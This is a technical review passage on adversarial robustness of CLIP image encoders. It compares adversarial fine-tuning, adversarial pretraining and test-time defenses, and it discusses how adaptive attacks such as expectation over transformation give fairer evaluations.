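Whether the added robustness is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker perturbs a share $p$ of all images, overall accuracy is $1-p$ times the clean accuracy plus $p$ times the robust accuracy. By these averages, FARE is more accurate overall than the original CLIP only when $p$ is above 38%, PMG-AFT above 42% and TeCoA above 47%. If one successful attack would do serious harm, the added robustness could still be worth it at a much lower $p$.

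PCAM, a set of tissue slides with two possible labels, slightly inflates the robust averages of TeCoA and PMG-AFT. TeCoA classifies 50.0% of clean slides and 48.2% of attacked ones correctly. A model that gave every slide the same label would do about as well, and no attack could change its answers. Without PCAM, TeCoA's robust average falls to 25.1% and PMG-AFT's to 27.6%, while FARE's rises to 20.3%.

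All the fine-tuned encoders improved on clean TinyImageNet images and got worse on average elsewhere, which Xing and colleagues call overfitting. Fine-tuning on unaltered images lowered the 16-dataset average by 5.7 points, while TeCoA lowered it by 21.3, so narrow tuning data alone doesn't explain the loss. Accuracy fell most on datasets whose classes look alike or differ from TinyImageNet's. TeCoA lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 30.0% on the dishes in Food101, but only from 96.4% to 87.4% on STL10, whose animals and vehicles are easy to tell apart.

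FARE's 16-point gain on TinyImageNet is puzzling. The method uses no labels and trains the encoder to match the original encoder's output, so it has no obvious way to learn the dataset's classes. When Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned with FARE on ImageNet, clean accuracy on that dataset fell slightly. The version in this comparison may therefore behave somewhat differently from theirs.

Xing and colleagues attribute both the robustness and the lost accuracy to the encoder's reduced sensitivity to random pixel noise, which they say falls by "orders of magnitude". FARE kept more sensitivity than TeCoA or PMG-AFT and was less robust. The researchers argue that a less sensitive encoder is also less expressive, and advise using adversarial fine-tuning sparingly.

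However, an encoder should be able to ignore changes of one colour step and still detect the shape of a headlight. The details that separate two car models are usually far larger than the perturbation budget, so the lost accuracy may come from how researchers have trained these encoders rather than from robustness itself.

### Does a larger tuning dataset help?

Tuning on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet gives much better results. The 2025 and 2026 studies by Xing and colleagues share 14 test datasets and use nearly the same test. On these datasets, TeCoA's robust accuracy rises from 25.5% with TinyImageNet to 33.8% with ImageNet, and its clean accuracy rises from 39.9% to 51.4%. PMG-AFT improves by similar amounts. FARE gains eight points of clean accuracy but only one point of robust accuracy. The learning rates also differed, so the tuning dataset may not explain all of the improvement.

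Schlarmann and colleagues' own ImageNet results are more favourable to FARE. They used the larger ViT-L/14, ten PGD steps in training and the first two attacks of AutoAttack in testing.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 other datasets | At 2/255, 13 other datasets | At 4/255, 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
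| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

At the perturbation budget used in training, FARE is as robust as TeCoA here and scores about seven points higher on clean images. In the 2026 study, FARE is 12 points less robust than TeCoA. Both studies used ImageNet for tuning, so the tuning data can't explain the different results. The remaining possible explanations are model size, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps in training.

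The number of attack steps is a plausible cause. At the start of FARE training, the new and old encoders are identical, so the loss and its gradient are both zero at the unperturbed image. The attack has to move away from that image before the gradient gives it a useful direction, and with only two steps it may never find a strong perturbation. TeCoA's loss doesn't have this problem. Neither study tested this explanation.

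A larger training budget trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by about six points for both methods, but raises robust accuracy at 4/255 by 11.9 points for FARE and 4.9 for TeCoA.

### One method that fails under AutoAttack

These defenses change only the encoder's weights, so an attacker who runs PGD or AutoAttack on the new encoder is attacking the whole defended system. This makes the results easier to trust than those of many other defenses, though the evaluation still needs a strong attack. In a 2026 study, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with four existing methods and with AdvFLYP, their new method, which learns from web captions. They tested each encoder on the 14 datasets with perturbations of up to 1/255.

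| Encoder | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with added terms | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

For most of these encoders, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by only one or two points more than PGD does. But TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness), the most robust of the four existing methods under PGD, has practically no robustness under AutoAttack.

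Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, describe TGA-ZSR, a training method that uses maps of the parts of an image that match a class text. Multiplying the features of each image patch by the text's embedding gives the map. Adversarial perturbations shift this map, so TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to make its map for a perturbed image resemble the original CLIP's map for the clean one. It also trains the encoder to keep its maps for clean images similar to the original CLIP's. An extension, Comp-TGA, adds the text "This is not a photo of a [class]" to help separate objects from their background. Yu and colleagues report gains in robust accuracy over earlier methods of 9.58% for TGA-ZSR and 11.95% for Comp-TGA across 16 datasets.

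The AutoAttack result casts serious doubt on the gain for TGA-ZSR. It comes from another team's training run with the published code, and Xing and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The most likely reason is that the extra terms made the gradients less useful to a ten-step attack without removing the perturbations that fool the encoder. Their test didn't include Comp-TGA.

### Captions instead of class names

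AdvFLYP continues training CLIP with its original contrastive loss, using one million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. It computes the perturbations for each batch of 256 images together, because each image's loss depends on the others in the batch. The aim is to match a perturbed dog photo to its own caption rather than to the same "a photo of a dog" as hundreds of other pictures.

The version with added terms uses PMG-AFT's two KL terms and two more that limit how far the embeddings move. The KL terms alone raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 37.4% and barely change clean accuracy. The embedding terms alone leave robustness the same but raise clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5%. With all four terms, the new encoder has higher overall accuracy than the original CLIP once an attacker perturbs more than about 14% of images.

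Xing and colleagues credit the match with CLIP's pretraining, in both the loss and the data. Their other experiments suggest that the wording of the texts does most of the work:

- Using the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class texts gave 31.2% under AutoAttack, slightly less than TeCoA.
- Replacing the class texts with descriptions written by a VLM, and using all the added terms, gave 36.9%.
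- Using web images and their captions with the same terms gave 37.7%.

PMG-AFT had reached 33.9%, so generated descriptions of ImageNet pictures account for about 3.0 of AdvFLYP's 3.8-point gain. The descriptions contain much more information about each picture than a class name does, and this apparently matters more than the picture's source.

More data also helps. When trained on 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, AdvFLYP reached only 31.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 53.7% on clean images. None of this gives much protection against larger perturbations. At 4/255, AdvFLYP keeps about 4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 2.5% for TeCoA, although all these encoders were trained only on perturbations of 1/255.

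Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, also focus on the texts, but on their role in the attack. They perturbed images of six kinds of animal to lower the similarity to "a photo of a [class]", and the similarity fell every time. When they measured similarity with richer descriptions of each class, only 64.8% of the perturbed images scored lower than the originals. Only 28.6% did with a measure that also compares crops of the image. They conclude that perturbations aimed at one phrase make poor training examples.

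Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFT, uses a language model to write many descriptions of each class and discards those that stray from the class's meaning. It then computes image perturbations that lower the average similarity to the remaining descriptions. They report at least 3.85% higher robust accuracy than earlier methods, averaged over 15 datasets not used in training. The descriptions improve training, but an attacker can still target whatever texts the system uses.

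### What about the text encoder?

All these methods keep the text encoder frozen, which seems to be the right choice for attacks on images. When Xing and colleagues trained it along with the image encoder, AdvFLYP's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% to 33.9%, and clean accuracy fell by two points. They suggest that training distorted the text embeddings meant to guide the image encoder.

A robust image encoder does not protect against altered text, such as a deliberately misspelled search query. *Robustness in Both Domains* fine-tunes the text encoder on adversarially altered texts, and the resulting encoder can be used with a robust image encoder.

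### Adversarial pretraining

Fine-tuning uses at most a few million images, while CLIP's pretraining used 400 million. Two projects led by Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie applied adversarial training at that scale. To save computation, both train mostly on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, the source of two of the encoders later tested in LLaVA. In the paper's trials with a ViT-B/16, halving the image width cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Without the final training stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

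The next table shows the results of scaling up. Computation is relative to the smallest run, and robust accuracy is accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Model | Data | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | also ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | also ImageNet-21K, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
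| ViT-L/16 | also LAION-400M, longer still | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | also DataComp-1B, longer still | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Scaling up ordinary CLIP models left their accuracy at zero under strong attacks. With adversarial training, larger models, more varied images and longer training all improve both robustness and clean accuracy. In the only comparison that isolates variety, adding ImageNet-21K without showing the model more images in total raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The web-scale runs also trained for much longer, so they don't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

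The largest AdvXL model, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier model reached 59.6% under the same attack, but AdvXL used about twelve times as much computation. AdvXL was also more robust to perturbations measured by norms other than the ℓ∞ norm used in its training. Its training ends with labelled ImageNet images, so these results are not zero-shot.

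ΔCLIP, from *Double Visual Defense*, is a zero-shot model. Its image encoder, a ViT-H/14 that takes images 336 pixels wide, was trained from scratch on adversarially perturbed images from DataComp-1B. Half of the captions came from the web and half from a language model. The text encoder had already been trained on clean data and was kept frozen. Training used about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The perturbation budget was 4/255 at first and 8/255 at the end.

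The table compares ΔCLIP with versions of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 under AutoAttack's first two methods at 4/255. The last two columns are averages calculated from the paper's results on nine datasets of objects, textures and satellite images.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
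| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

On photographs of cars labelled by exact model, ΔCLIP scored 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack, while FARE scored 63.8% and 12.7%. An encoder can evidently resist small perturbations without losing the ability to recognise fine detail.

The protection is uneven, however. ΔCLIP recognised 37.8% of clean satellite images, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP. Under attack it recognised only 5.0%, which is worse than FARE. On ImageNet-A's unusual photographs, its clean accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the original. *Double Visual Defense* attributes FARE's and TeCoA's losses to overfitting on ImageNet. By the same logic, ΔCLIP may do badly on kinds of images that are rare in DataComp.

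### Is it better to start from scratch?

*Double Visual Defense* presents ΔCLIP's lead as a reason to prefer adversarial pretraining to later fine-tuning, but the models being compared also differ in many other ways. ΔCLIP is a larger network, takes larger images and was trained on richer captions. It was also trained on more than 2,000 times as many perturbed images as Schlarmann and colleagues used for FARE. That much adversarial training might greatly improve any encoder, whatever its starting weights.

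Two of the older ImageNet classifiers that Wang and colleagues list next to AdvXL allow a closer comparison. One ConvNeXt-L, trained adversarially on 384 million images counting repeats, scored 58.5% under AutoAttack. Another, which started from ordinary pretrained weights and had a slightly different first layer, scored 57.7% after 128 million. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to have been a useful start. These are supervised networks much smaller than ΔCLIP, so the same may not hold for CLIP.

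The missing experiment is to give an ordinary ViT-H/14 CLIP model long adversarial training on DataComp-1B, with ΔCLIP's captions, image sizes and attacks. If the resulting model matched ΔCLIP with less computation, developers could make existing encoders robust without discarding their pretraining.

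## How do defenses applied at inference work?

A test-time defense leaves CLIP's pretrained weights unchanged and acts when the system classifies an image. It can alter the image before encoding it, adapt the class texts, or correct the image's embedding. These methods don't require adversarial training, and many lower clean accuracy by only a few percentage points. The robust accuracies below all come from defense-unaware attacks, in which the attacker has CLIP's weights but computes the perturbation as if there were no defense. Attackers who know about the defense succeed much more often.

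### Noise, crops and flips

An attack computes its perturbation for one exact arrangement of pixels. Flipping, cropping or adding noise to the image can spoil the perturbation while leaving the object easy to recognise. Belousov and colleagues propose dithering, which redraws the image with fewer colour levels and spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. This can overwrite small perturbations.

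Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE) combines CLIP's predictions for several altered copies of an image, called views. Xing and colleagues tested it with nine views, made by flipping and cropping, on the 16 datasets where ordinary CLIP scored 2.7% under attack at 1/255. TTE raised this score to 33.3% without lowering clean accuracy, but the result varied between runs, with a standard deviation of four points. Under attack at 4/255, TTE scored only 7.8%.

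Random noise works only if it is strong. Noise of up to 4/255 gave 3.9% accuracy in the same test at 1/255. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested noise of up to 48/255 on a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, using eight datasets and a 100-step attack at 4/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.01% to 60.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 65.5%, so it would help to add the noise only to attacked images.

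### The test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues' own method, the test-time counterattack (TTC), uses PGD to defend the image. For an image $x$ and image encoder $f$, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise $\delta_0$ of up to 4/255 to the image, and encode the image with and without the noise.
2. Measure how far the noise moved the embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+\delta_0)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

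3. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, stop and classify the noisy image.
4. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, run a few steps of PGD to push the embedding as far as possible from $f(x)$, changing each channel by at most 4/255.
5. Average the starting noise and the perturbations from all the steps, add the result to the image and classify it.

If the embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, $\tau$ is 0.15 and the counterattack goes ahead. The final average weights perturbation $i$ in proportion to $e^{2i}$. With two counterattack steps, the starting noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the perturbation after the first step gets 11.7%, and the one after the second gets 86.7%.

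The counterattack needs no labels or class texts. If an attacker has moved an image's embedding to the wrong place, moving it away from there may help. But Su and Balogh (2025) point out in *ATAC* that nothing in the objective steers the embedding towards the correct class.

The table gives TTC's results under a ten-step PGD attack. Xing and colleagues used two counterattack steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255.

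| | Attacked at 1/255, 16 datasets | Attacked at 4/255, 16 datasets | Clean, 16 datasets | Clean, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 2.7% | 0.09% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| TTC, two steps | 39.2% | – | 59.8% | 49.4% |
| TTC, five steps | – | 20.6% | 56.0% | 34.0% |

On ImageNet, two steps lower clean accuracy by 10 points and five lower it by 26. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how strong the attack will be, or whether there is one. The average clean loss of 1.8 points for two steps is misleadingly low because random noise happens to help on EuroSAT's satellite images. Without EuroSAT, the loss is 2.6 points.

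Raising the threshold for $\tau$ from 0.1, where TTC leaves most images alone, to 0.4 increases its accuracy under attack from 18.1% to 44.5% but lowers its accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 47.8%.

Two older methods that also optimise a change to the image did much worse at 1/255. Anti-adversary, which reached 12.0%, strengthens CLIP's current answer, even though that answer is usually wrong for an attacked image. Hedge Defense, which raises the loss for all classes at once, reached 13.8%.

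### Are attacked images unusually stable?

Xing and colleagues found that noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, a pattern they call "false stability". TTC therefore counterattacks images whose embeddings barely move under noise.

Their explanation starts from the same approximation as before, $f(x+n)\approx f(x)+Jn$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $n$ is small random noise. The attack has moved the image along the direction in which $J$ most increases the loss, while random noise spreads over all directions and has only a tiny component along that one. They conclude that noise moves an attacked image's embedding less.

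This argument is incomplete, because random noise has only a tiny component along the attack direction at the clean image too. If noise changes each channel independently by up to $\epsilon$, with all values equally likely, the average squared movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2$$

False stability requires this sum to be smaller for the attacked image than for the clean one. Following the gradient doesn't guarantee that, so the evidence for false stability comes from the measurement rather than the derivation.

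Stronger noise reverses the pattern. Xing and colleagues had already noticed that attacked images move disproportionately more as noise increases. Malik and colleagues tested a wider range of noise strengths and found that attacked images eventually move much more than clean ones. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise, with changes to colour and geometry, and at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

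The two findings are compatible, but the first-order approximation can't explain both. Under that approximation, movement is proportional to the noise, so an image that moves less at 4/255 should also move less at 24/255. The reversal must come from the curvature the approximation leaves out.

Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack puts the embedding in a small, fragile region far from the embeddings of ordinary images. Weak noise leaves it there, while strong noise disrupts the perturbation and lets the embedding return. Suppose the attack moved the embedding by 1.2 and strong noise moves the clean image's embedding by 0.5. For the same noise to bring both embeddings to the same place, it must move the attacked one by at least 0.7. They found that attacked embeddings become more similar to clean ones as noise increases, which supports this account. FARE and ΔCLIP, which were trained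 on perturbed images, show no clear difference between clean and attacked images.

### Which images need defending?

The reversal is a problem for TTC because it defends only images with low drift. If an attack is strong enough that noise of 4/255 moves the embedding by 20%, TTC does not counterattack. Several later methods therefore treat high drift as the sign of an attack.

Malik and colleagues kept TTC's counterattack but changed the rule for starting it. Their drift gate adds noise of up to 24/255 and starts the counterattack only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85. The table shows results for the ViT-L/14 under the 100-step attack at 4/255.

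| When the counterattack runs | Under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 70.9% | 21.3% |
| When drift under weak noise is low (TTC's rule) | 69.7% | 61.7% |
| When drift under strong noise is high | 69.6% | 73.2% |

The drift gate left 90% of clean images unchanged. Malik and colleagues chose its threshold using the same eight datasets, which may have inflated these results. But they kept the threshold fixed for a test on ImageNet and four of its variants, where the average of clean and robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2%.

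*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares an image's drift at two noise levels, 4/255 and 32/255. If the difference is large, which suggests an attack, the image gets a full counterattack. The method also adjusts the strength of the starting noise for each image and finishes with TTE. On 16 datasets, its accuracy was 55.1% under PGD at 1/255 and 60.4% on clean images. TTE alone had reached 33.3% in Xing and colleagues' test, so some of the gain over TTC probably comes from combining views.

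In an ablation, Deng and colleagues replaced their detection rule with TTC's and left the rest of the defense unchanged. Accuracy fell from 55.1% to 46.7% under PGD and from 56.9% to 10.4% under AutoAttack, so TTC's rule must have missed many of the images that AutoAttack produced.

### Searching more widely

Another way to improve TTC is to change the counterattack itself. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that plain PGD explores too few directions. Their method, DOC, adds a random orthogonal vector to each gradient and uses momentum. On 16 datasets at 4/255, it scored 31.0% under attack and 58.3% on clean images, compared with 21.2% and 55.6% for TTC in the same study.

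Making the vector perpendicular to the gradient probably matters little, because a random vector in an image with 150,528 channel values is already almost perpendicular to it, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. The gain more likely comes from the randomness and the momentum.

DOC also measures drift differently, by averaging the change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies of the image. This measure mainly improves accuracy on clean images. Jiang and colleagues write that attacked images drift more than clean ones, yet their formula, like TTC's, applies the strongest counterattack to the images that drift least.

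MAC (multi-view guided adaptive counterattack) changes both the search and the detection rule. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, make one randomly altered copy of the image and counterattack the copy and the original separately, with a budget of 8/255. They then apply another random alteration to each view and measure its relative drift $d$. The counterattack on that view gets the weight

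$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}}$$

The weight rises from 12% at a drift of 0.68 to 88% at 0.72, so what Kim and Um call soft weighting is in practice close to an on-off switch. The defense then averages CLIP's scores for the two views.

On ten datasets, under a 100-step attack at 4/255, MAC reached 45.2% accuracy and TTC reached 6.8%. Using two views instead of one accounts for nearly five points of MAC's accuracy. The detection rule matters far more. Kim and Um report very low robustness when MAC uses TTC's rule instead of its own.

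### Adapting the prompt

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT) adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image. It creates many views of the image, 64 in Su and Balogh's comparison, and changes the class prompts slightly to lower the entropy of CLIP's predictions for the views. For a view with class probabilities $p_k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is lower when the prediction is more confident and zero when one class has all the probability. R-TPT then averages the predictions, giving less weight to views whose embeddings have no close neighbours among the others.

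Despite the name, the prompt tuning contributes almost nothing to robustness. Malik and colleagues tested the parts separately on the ViT-L/14 at 4/255:

| Method | Under attack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over views | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Weighted average over views | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| R-TPT (weighted average and prompt tuning) | 61.9% | 75.7% |

R-TPT therefore works mainly as a refined version of TTE. Malik and colleagues raised accuracy under attack to 72.2% by adding the drift-gated counterattack before R-TPT.

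### Correcting the embedding

The simplest embedding correction is AOM (anchor-guided one-step linear movement). It averages the embeddings of several noisy copies to get an anchor $a$ and replaces the image's embedding with

$$(1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha a$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the anchor itself, while $\alpha=1.4$ goes past it by 40% of the distance from $f(x)$ to the anchor. In Malik and colleagues' tests, $\alpha=1.4$ gave 73.7% accuracy under attack but only 53.9% on clean images. Using this setting only on images with high drift gave 72.4% under attack and 72.9% on clean images.

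ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction) overshoots much further. Su and Balogh flip the image once and rotate it by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, which gives five views. They measure the shift from the original embedding to each view's embedding. For a clean image, the shifts point in different directions. For an attacked image, they tend to agree, because each alteration partly undoes the same perturbation. If the average cosine similarity between the shifts and their mean $\bar d$ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces $f(x)$ with

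$$f(x)+7\bar d$$

(Su and Balogh print the shifts with the opposite sign, which would push the embedding away from the views, but their description implies the direction given here.)

ATAC's accuracy on attacked images looks too high. On 13 datasets at 4/255, it scored 80.9% on attacked images and 60.2% on clean ones. On Country211, where CLIP has to guess which country a photo is from, it scored 65.6% on attacked images and 16.5% on clean ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the unaltered image.

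Su and Balogh attribute this to the attacker's use of the true label. The attack pushes the embedding away from the correct class, so the reverse direction points towards that class. By moving the embedding past its original position in that direction, ATAC can correct even images that CLIP misclassifies without an attack. They tested this explanation on six datasets, using attacks that reveal different amounts of information about the label.

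| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.4% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.03% | 54.1% |
| Pushing the embedding away from its original position | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

ATAC's accuracy rises when the attacker can make larger changes, so the standard attack is the wrong test for this defense. The attacks in the last three rows are better tests, but none of them is adapted to the defense either.

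COLA (cross-modality alignment), from *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses text descriptions of the classes to correct the image embedding. It takes 50 descriptions of each class, nearly all written by a language model, and finds the 256 main directions in which the descriptions' embeddings vary. It then projects the image embedding onto these directions to remove distortions unrelated to the classes.

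By itself, such a projection can do little to change a label. If $U$ holds perpendicular, unit-length directions that span all the class texts, then for any class text $t$

$$(UU^{\top}f(x))\cdot t=f(x)\cdot(UU^{\top}t)=f(x)\cdot t$$

COLA projects an image's embedding onto a subspace built from the class text embeddings. If the projection kept every direction those embeddings span, each class's score before normalisation would stay the same, and so would the order of the classes. COLA keeps only some of the directions, so the scores can change slightly. In Zhu and colleagues' ablation, the projection added little more than three points of robust accuracy under PGD.

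Most of the gain must come from the other part of COLA, which compares five views of the image with the 50 descriptions of each class. It uses optimal transport, which pairs two weighted sets so that the weighted average distance between paired items is as small as possible. The distance here is one minus the similarity. Suppose two equally weighted views have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to one description, and 0.22 and 0.28 to another. Pairing the first view with the first description and the second with the second gives an average distance of 0.71, while the reverse pairing gives 0.79, so optimal transport uses the first pairing. COLA predicts the class with the smallest average distance.

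On ImageNet, COLA scored 62.8% on clean images and 50.0% under attack at 1/255. Zhu and colleagues claim gains of more than 50 points over TTC on some datasets at 4/255, but their table shows gains of 6 to 11 points on the datasets they name.

### Comparing results and costs

Each study in the next table also tested TTC, which provides a common reference. Figures can't be compared across rows because the datasets, attacks and sometimes the encoders differ. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy under attack, then accuracy on clean images. The last column gives processing time as a multiple of TTC's on the same hardware.

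| Method | Encoder and test | Result | TTC in the same test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPT-Noise | ViT-B/32, 16 datasets, 10 steps at 1/255 | 55.1%, 60.4% | 39.2%, 59.8% | 1.7 |
| COLA | ViT-B/32, ImageNet, 10 steps at 1/255 | 50.0%, 62.8% | 40.0%, 51.7% | 0.7 |
| DOC | ViT-B/32, 16 datasets, 10 steps at 4/255 | 31.0%, 58.3% | 21.2%, 55.6% | – |
| ATAC | ViT-B/32, 13 datasets, 10 steps at 4/255 | 80.9%, 60.2% | 19.7%, 58.7% | 0.9 |
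| MAC | ViT-B/32, 10 datasets, 100 steps at 4/255 | 45.2%, 58.7% | 6.8%, 56.6% | 1.8 |
| R-TPT | ViT-B/32, 10 datasets, 100 steps at 4/255 | 37.5%, 59.3% | 6.8%, 56.6% | 84 |
| Drift-gated TTC | ViT-L/14, 8 datasets, 100 steps at 4/255 | 69.6%, 73.2% | 69.7%, 61.7% | – |

The drift gate needs one extra pass through the encoder, but it lets the defense skip the counterattack on most clean images. R-TPT is the slowest method here because it tunes the prompt separately for each image. In Su and Balogh's measurements, 1,000 images took 3.6 seconds with undefended CLIP, 18 with ATAC, 21 with TTC and 916 with R-TPT.

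Even the results for TTC are inconsistent. Deng and colleagues measured 6.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, while Jiang and colleagues measured about 22% at the much larger budget of 4/255, also over 16 datasets. Neither study explains the difference, which may depend on how each team configured TTC and AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is also not necessarily a harder test than PGD when it runs only against undefended CLIP. MAC scored 47.4% under AutoAttack and 45.2% under PGD, and FPT-Noise also did slightly better under AutoAttack. In these tests, AutoAttack searches for images that fool the undefended encoder, without favouring those that will still fool it after the defense has altered them.

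## Do test-time defenses survive an attacker who knows about them?

The evidence so far suggests that test-time defenses mostly do not survive an attacker who knows about them. Researchers have attacked two such defenses for CLIP, TTC and ATAC, as complete systems, and both lost at least 90% of their robust accuracy. A third, BaP, kept about two-thirds of its robust accuracy under an attack that accounted for only part of the defense. The main results for other test-time defenses come from attacks on undefended CLIP, so they don't measure how robust the defended systems are to an attacker who knows about the defense.

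### What "white-box" leaves out

A white-box attack uses the model's weights, but in papers on test-time defenses "the model" usually means CLIP without the defense. Malik and colleagues, who proposed the drift gate, computed their attacks "against the base CLIP model before applying any test-time defense". In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) describe a "white-box adversary" whose attack "does not observe the defensive intervention". They adopted this setting from earlier work, including TTC, DOC, MAC and AOM.

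Let $f$ be undefended CLIP and $g$ the whole defended system. The attacker in these tests looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss of $f(x+\delta)$, but the user gets the answer $g(x+\delta)$. This is in effect a transfer attack with $f$ as the surrogate. The measured accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy of $g$, but it may be very loose because nobody has searched for the perturbations that fool $g$. For adversarially trained encoders, $f$ and $g$ are the same.

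ReACT-CLIP's own results show that accuracy measured under an attack can overstate robust accuracy. The defense measures how far weak and strong noise move an image's embedding, then uses this to decide whether and how strongly to correct it. Under 100-step PGD on nine datasets, its accuracy was 59.0% at 1/255 and 64.3% at 16/255, almost as high as on clean images (64.6%). But an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can also use every perturbation that works at 1/255, so true robust accuracy at 16/255 can't be higher than 59.0%.

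*ReACT-CLIP* says the score is lower at 1/255 because weakly attacked images are hard to tell from clean ones. In a ten-step test, the detector missed about 7% of attacked images at 1/255 and almost none at 4/255 or above. Those attacks weren't designed to avoid detection, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it.

### What an adaptive attack has to do

An adaptive attack computes its loss on the output of the defended system. If the defense makes random choices $r$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

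$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(g_r(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

Averaging over the random choices is called expectation over transformation (EOT). In practice, the attacker draws $m$ random choices at each step and averages the gradients:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(g_{r_j}(x+\delta),y)$$

As a toy example of why this matters, suppose a classifier takes a single number instead of an image. It recognises a dog at every value except those between 1.0 and 1.2 and those above 3. The dog's original value is 0, and the attacker can change it by up to 4. The defense adds random noise between −1 and 1 to the value before classification.

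| Value after the attack | Error rate, undefended | Error rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 10% |
| 3.1 | 100% | 55% |
| 4.0 | 100% | 100% |

An attack on the undefended classifier can stop at a value of 1.1, the nearest error, where the defense looks 90% accurate. An attacker who averages over the noise moves the value to 4.0, where the defense always fails. Even the weaker attack, with a 10% chance of causing an error each time, produces at least one error 65% of the time if the attacker can submit the same input ten times.

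In a real image, averaging also makes the direction of each step more reliable. If five noisy copies give gradients of +3, −1, +2, −2 and +3 for one channel, their average is +1, so the attacker should raise that channel. With only one copy, the attacker would have a two-in-five chance of moving it the wrong way.

Detectors and thresholds create a different difficulty for the attacker, because a hard on-off decision has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The steep weighting curve in Kim and Um's defense, MAC, causes nearly the same problem. Its slope falls from 25 at a drift of 0.70 to about 0.0000002 at 0.90. An attacker can get around this by using the real curve to compute the system's output and a less steep one to compute the gradient.

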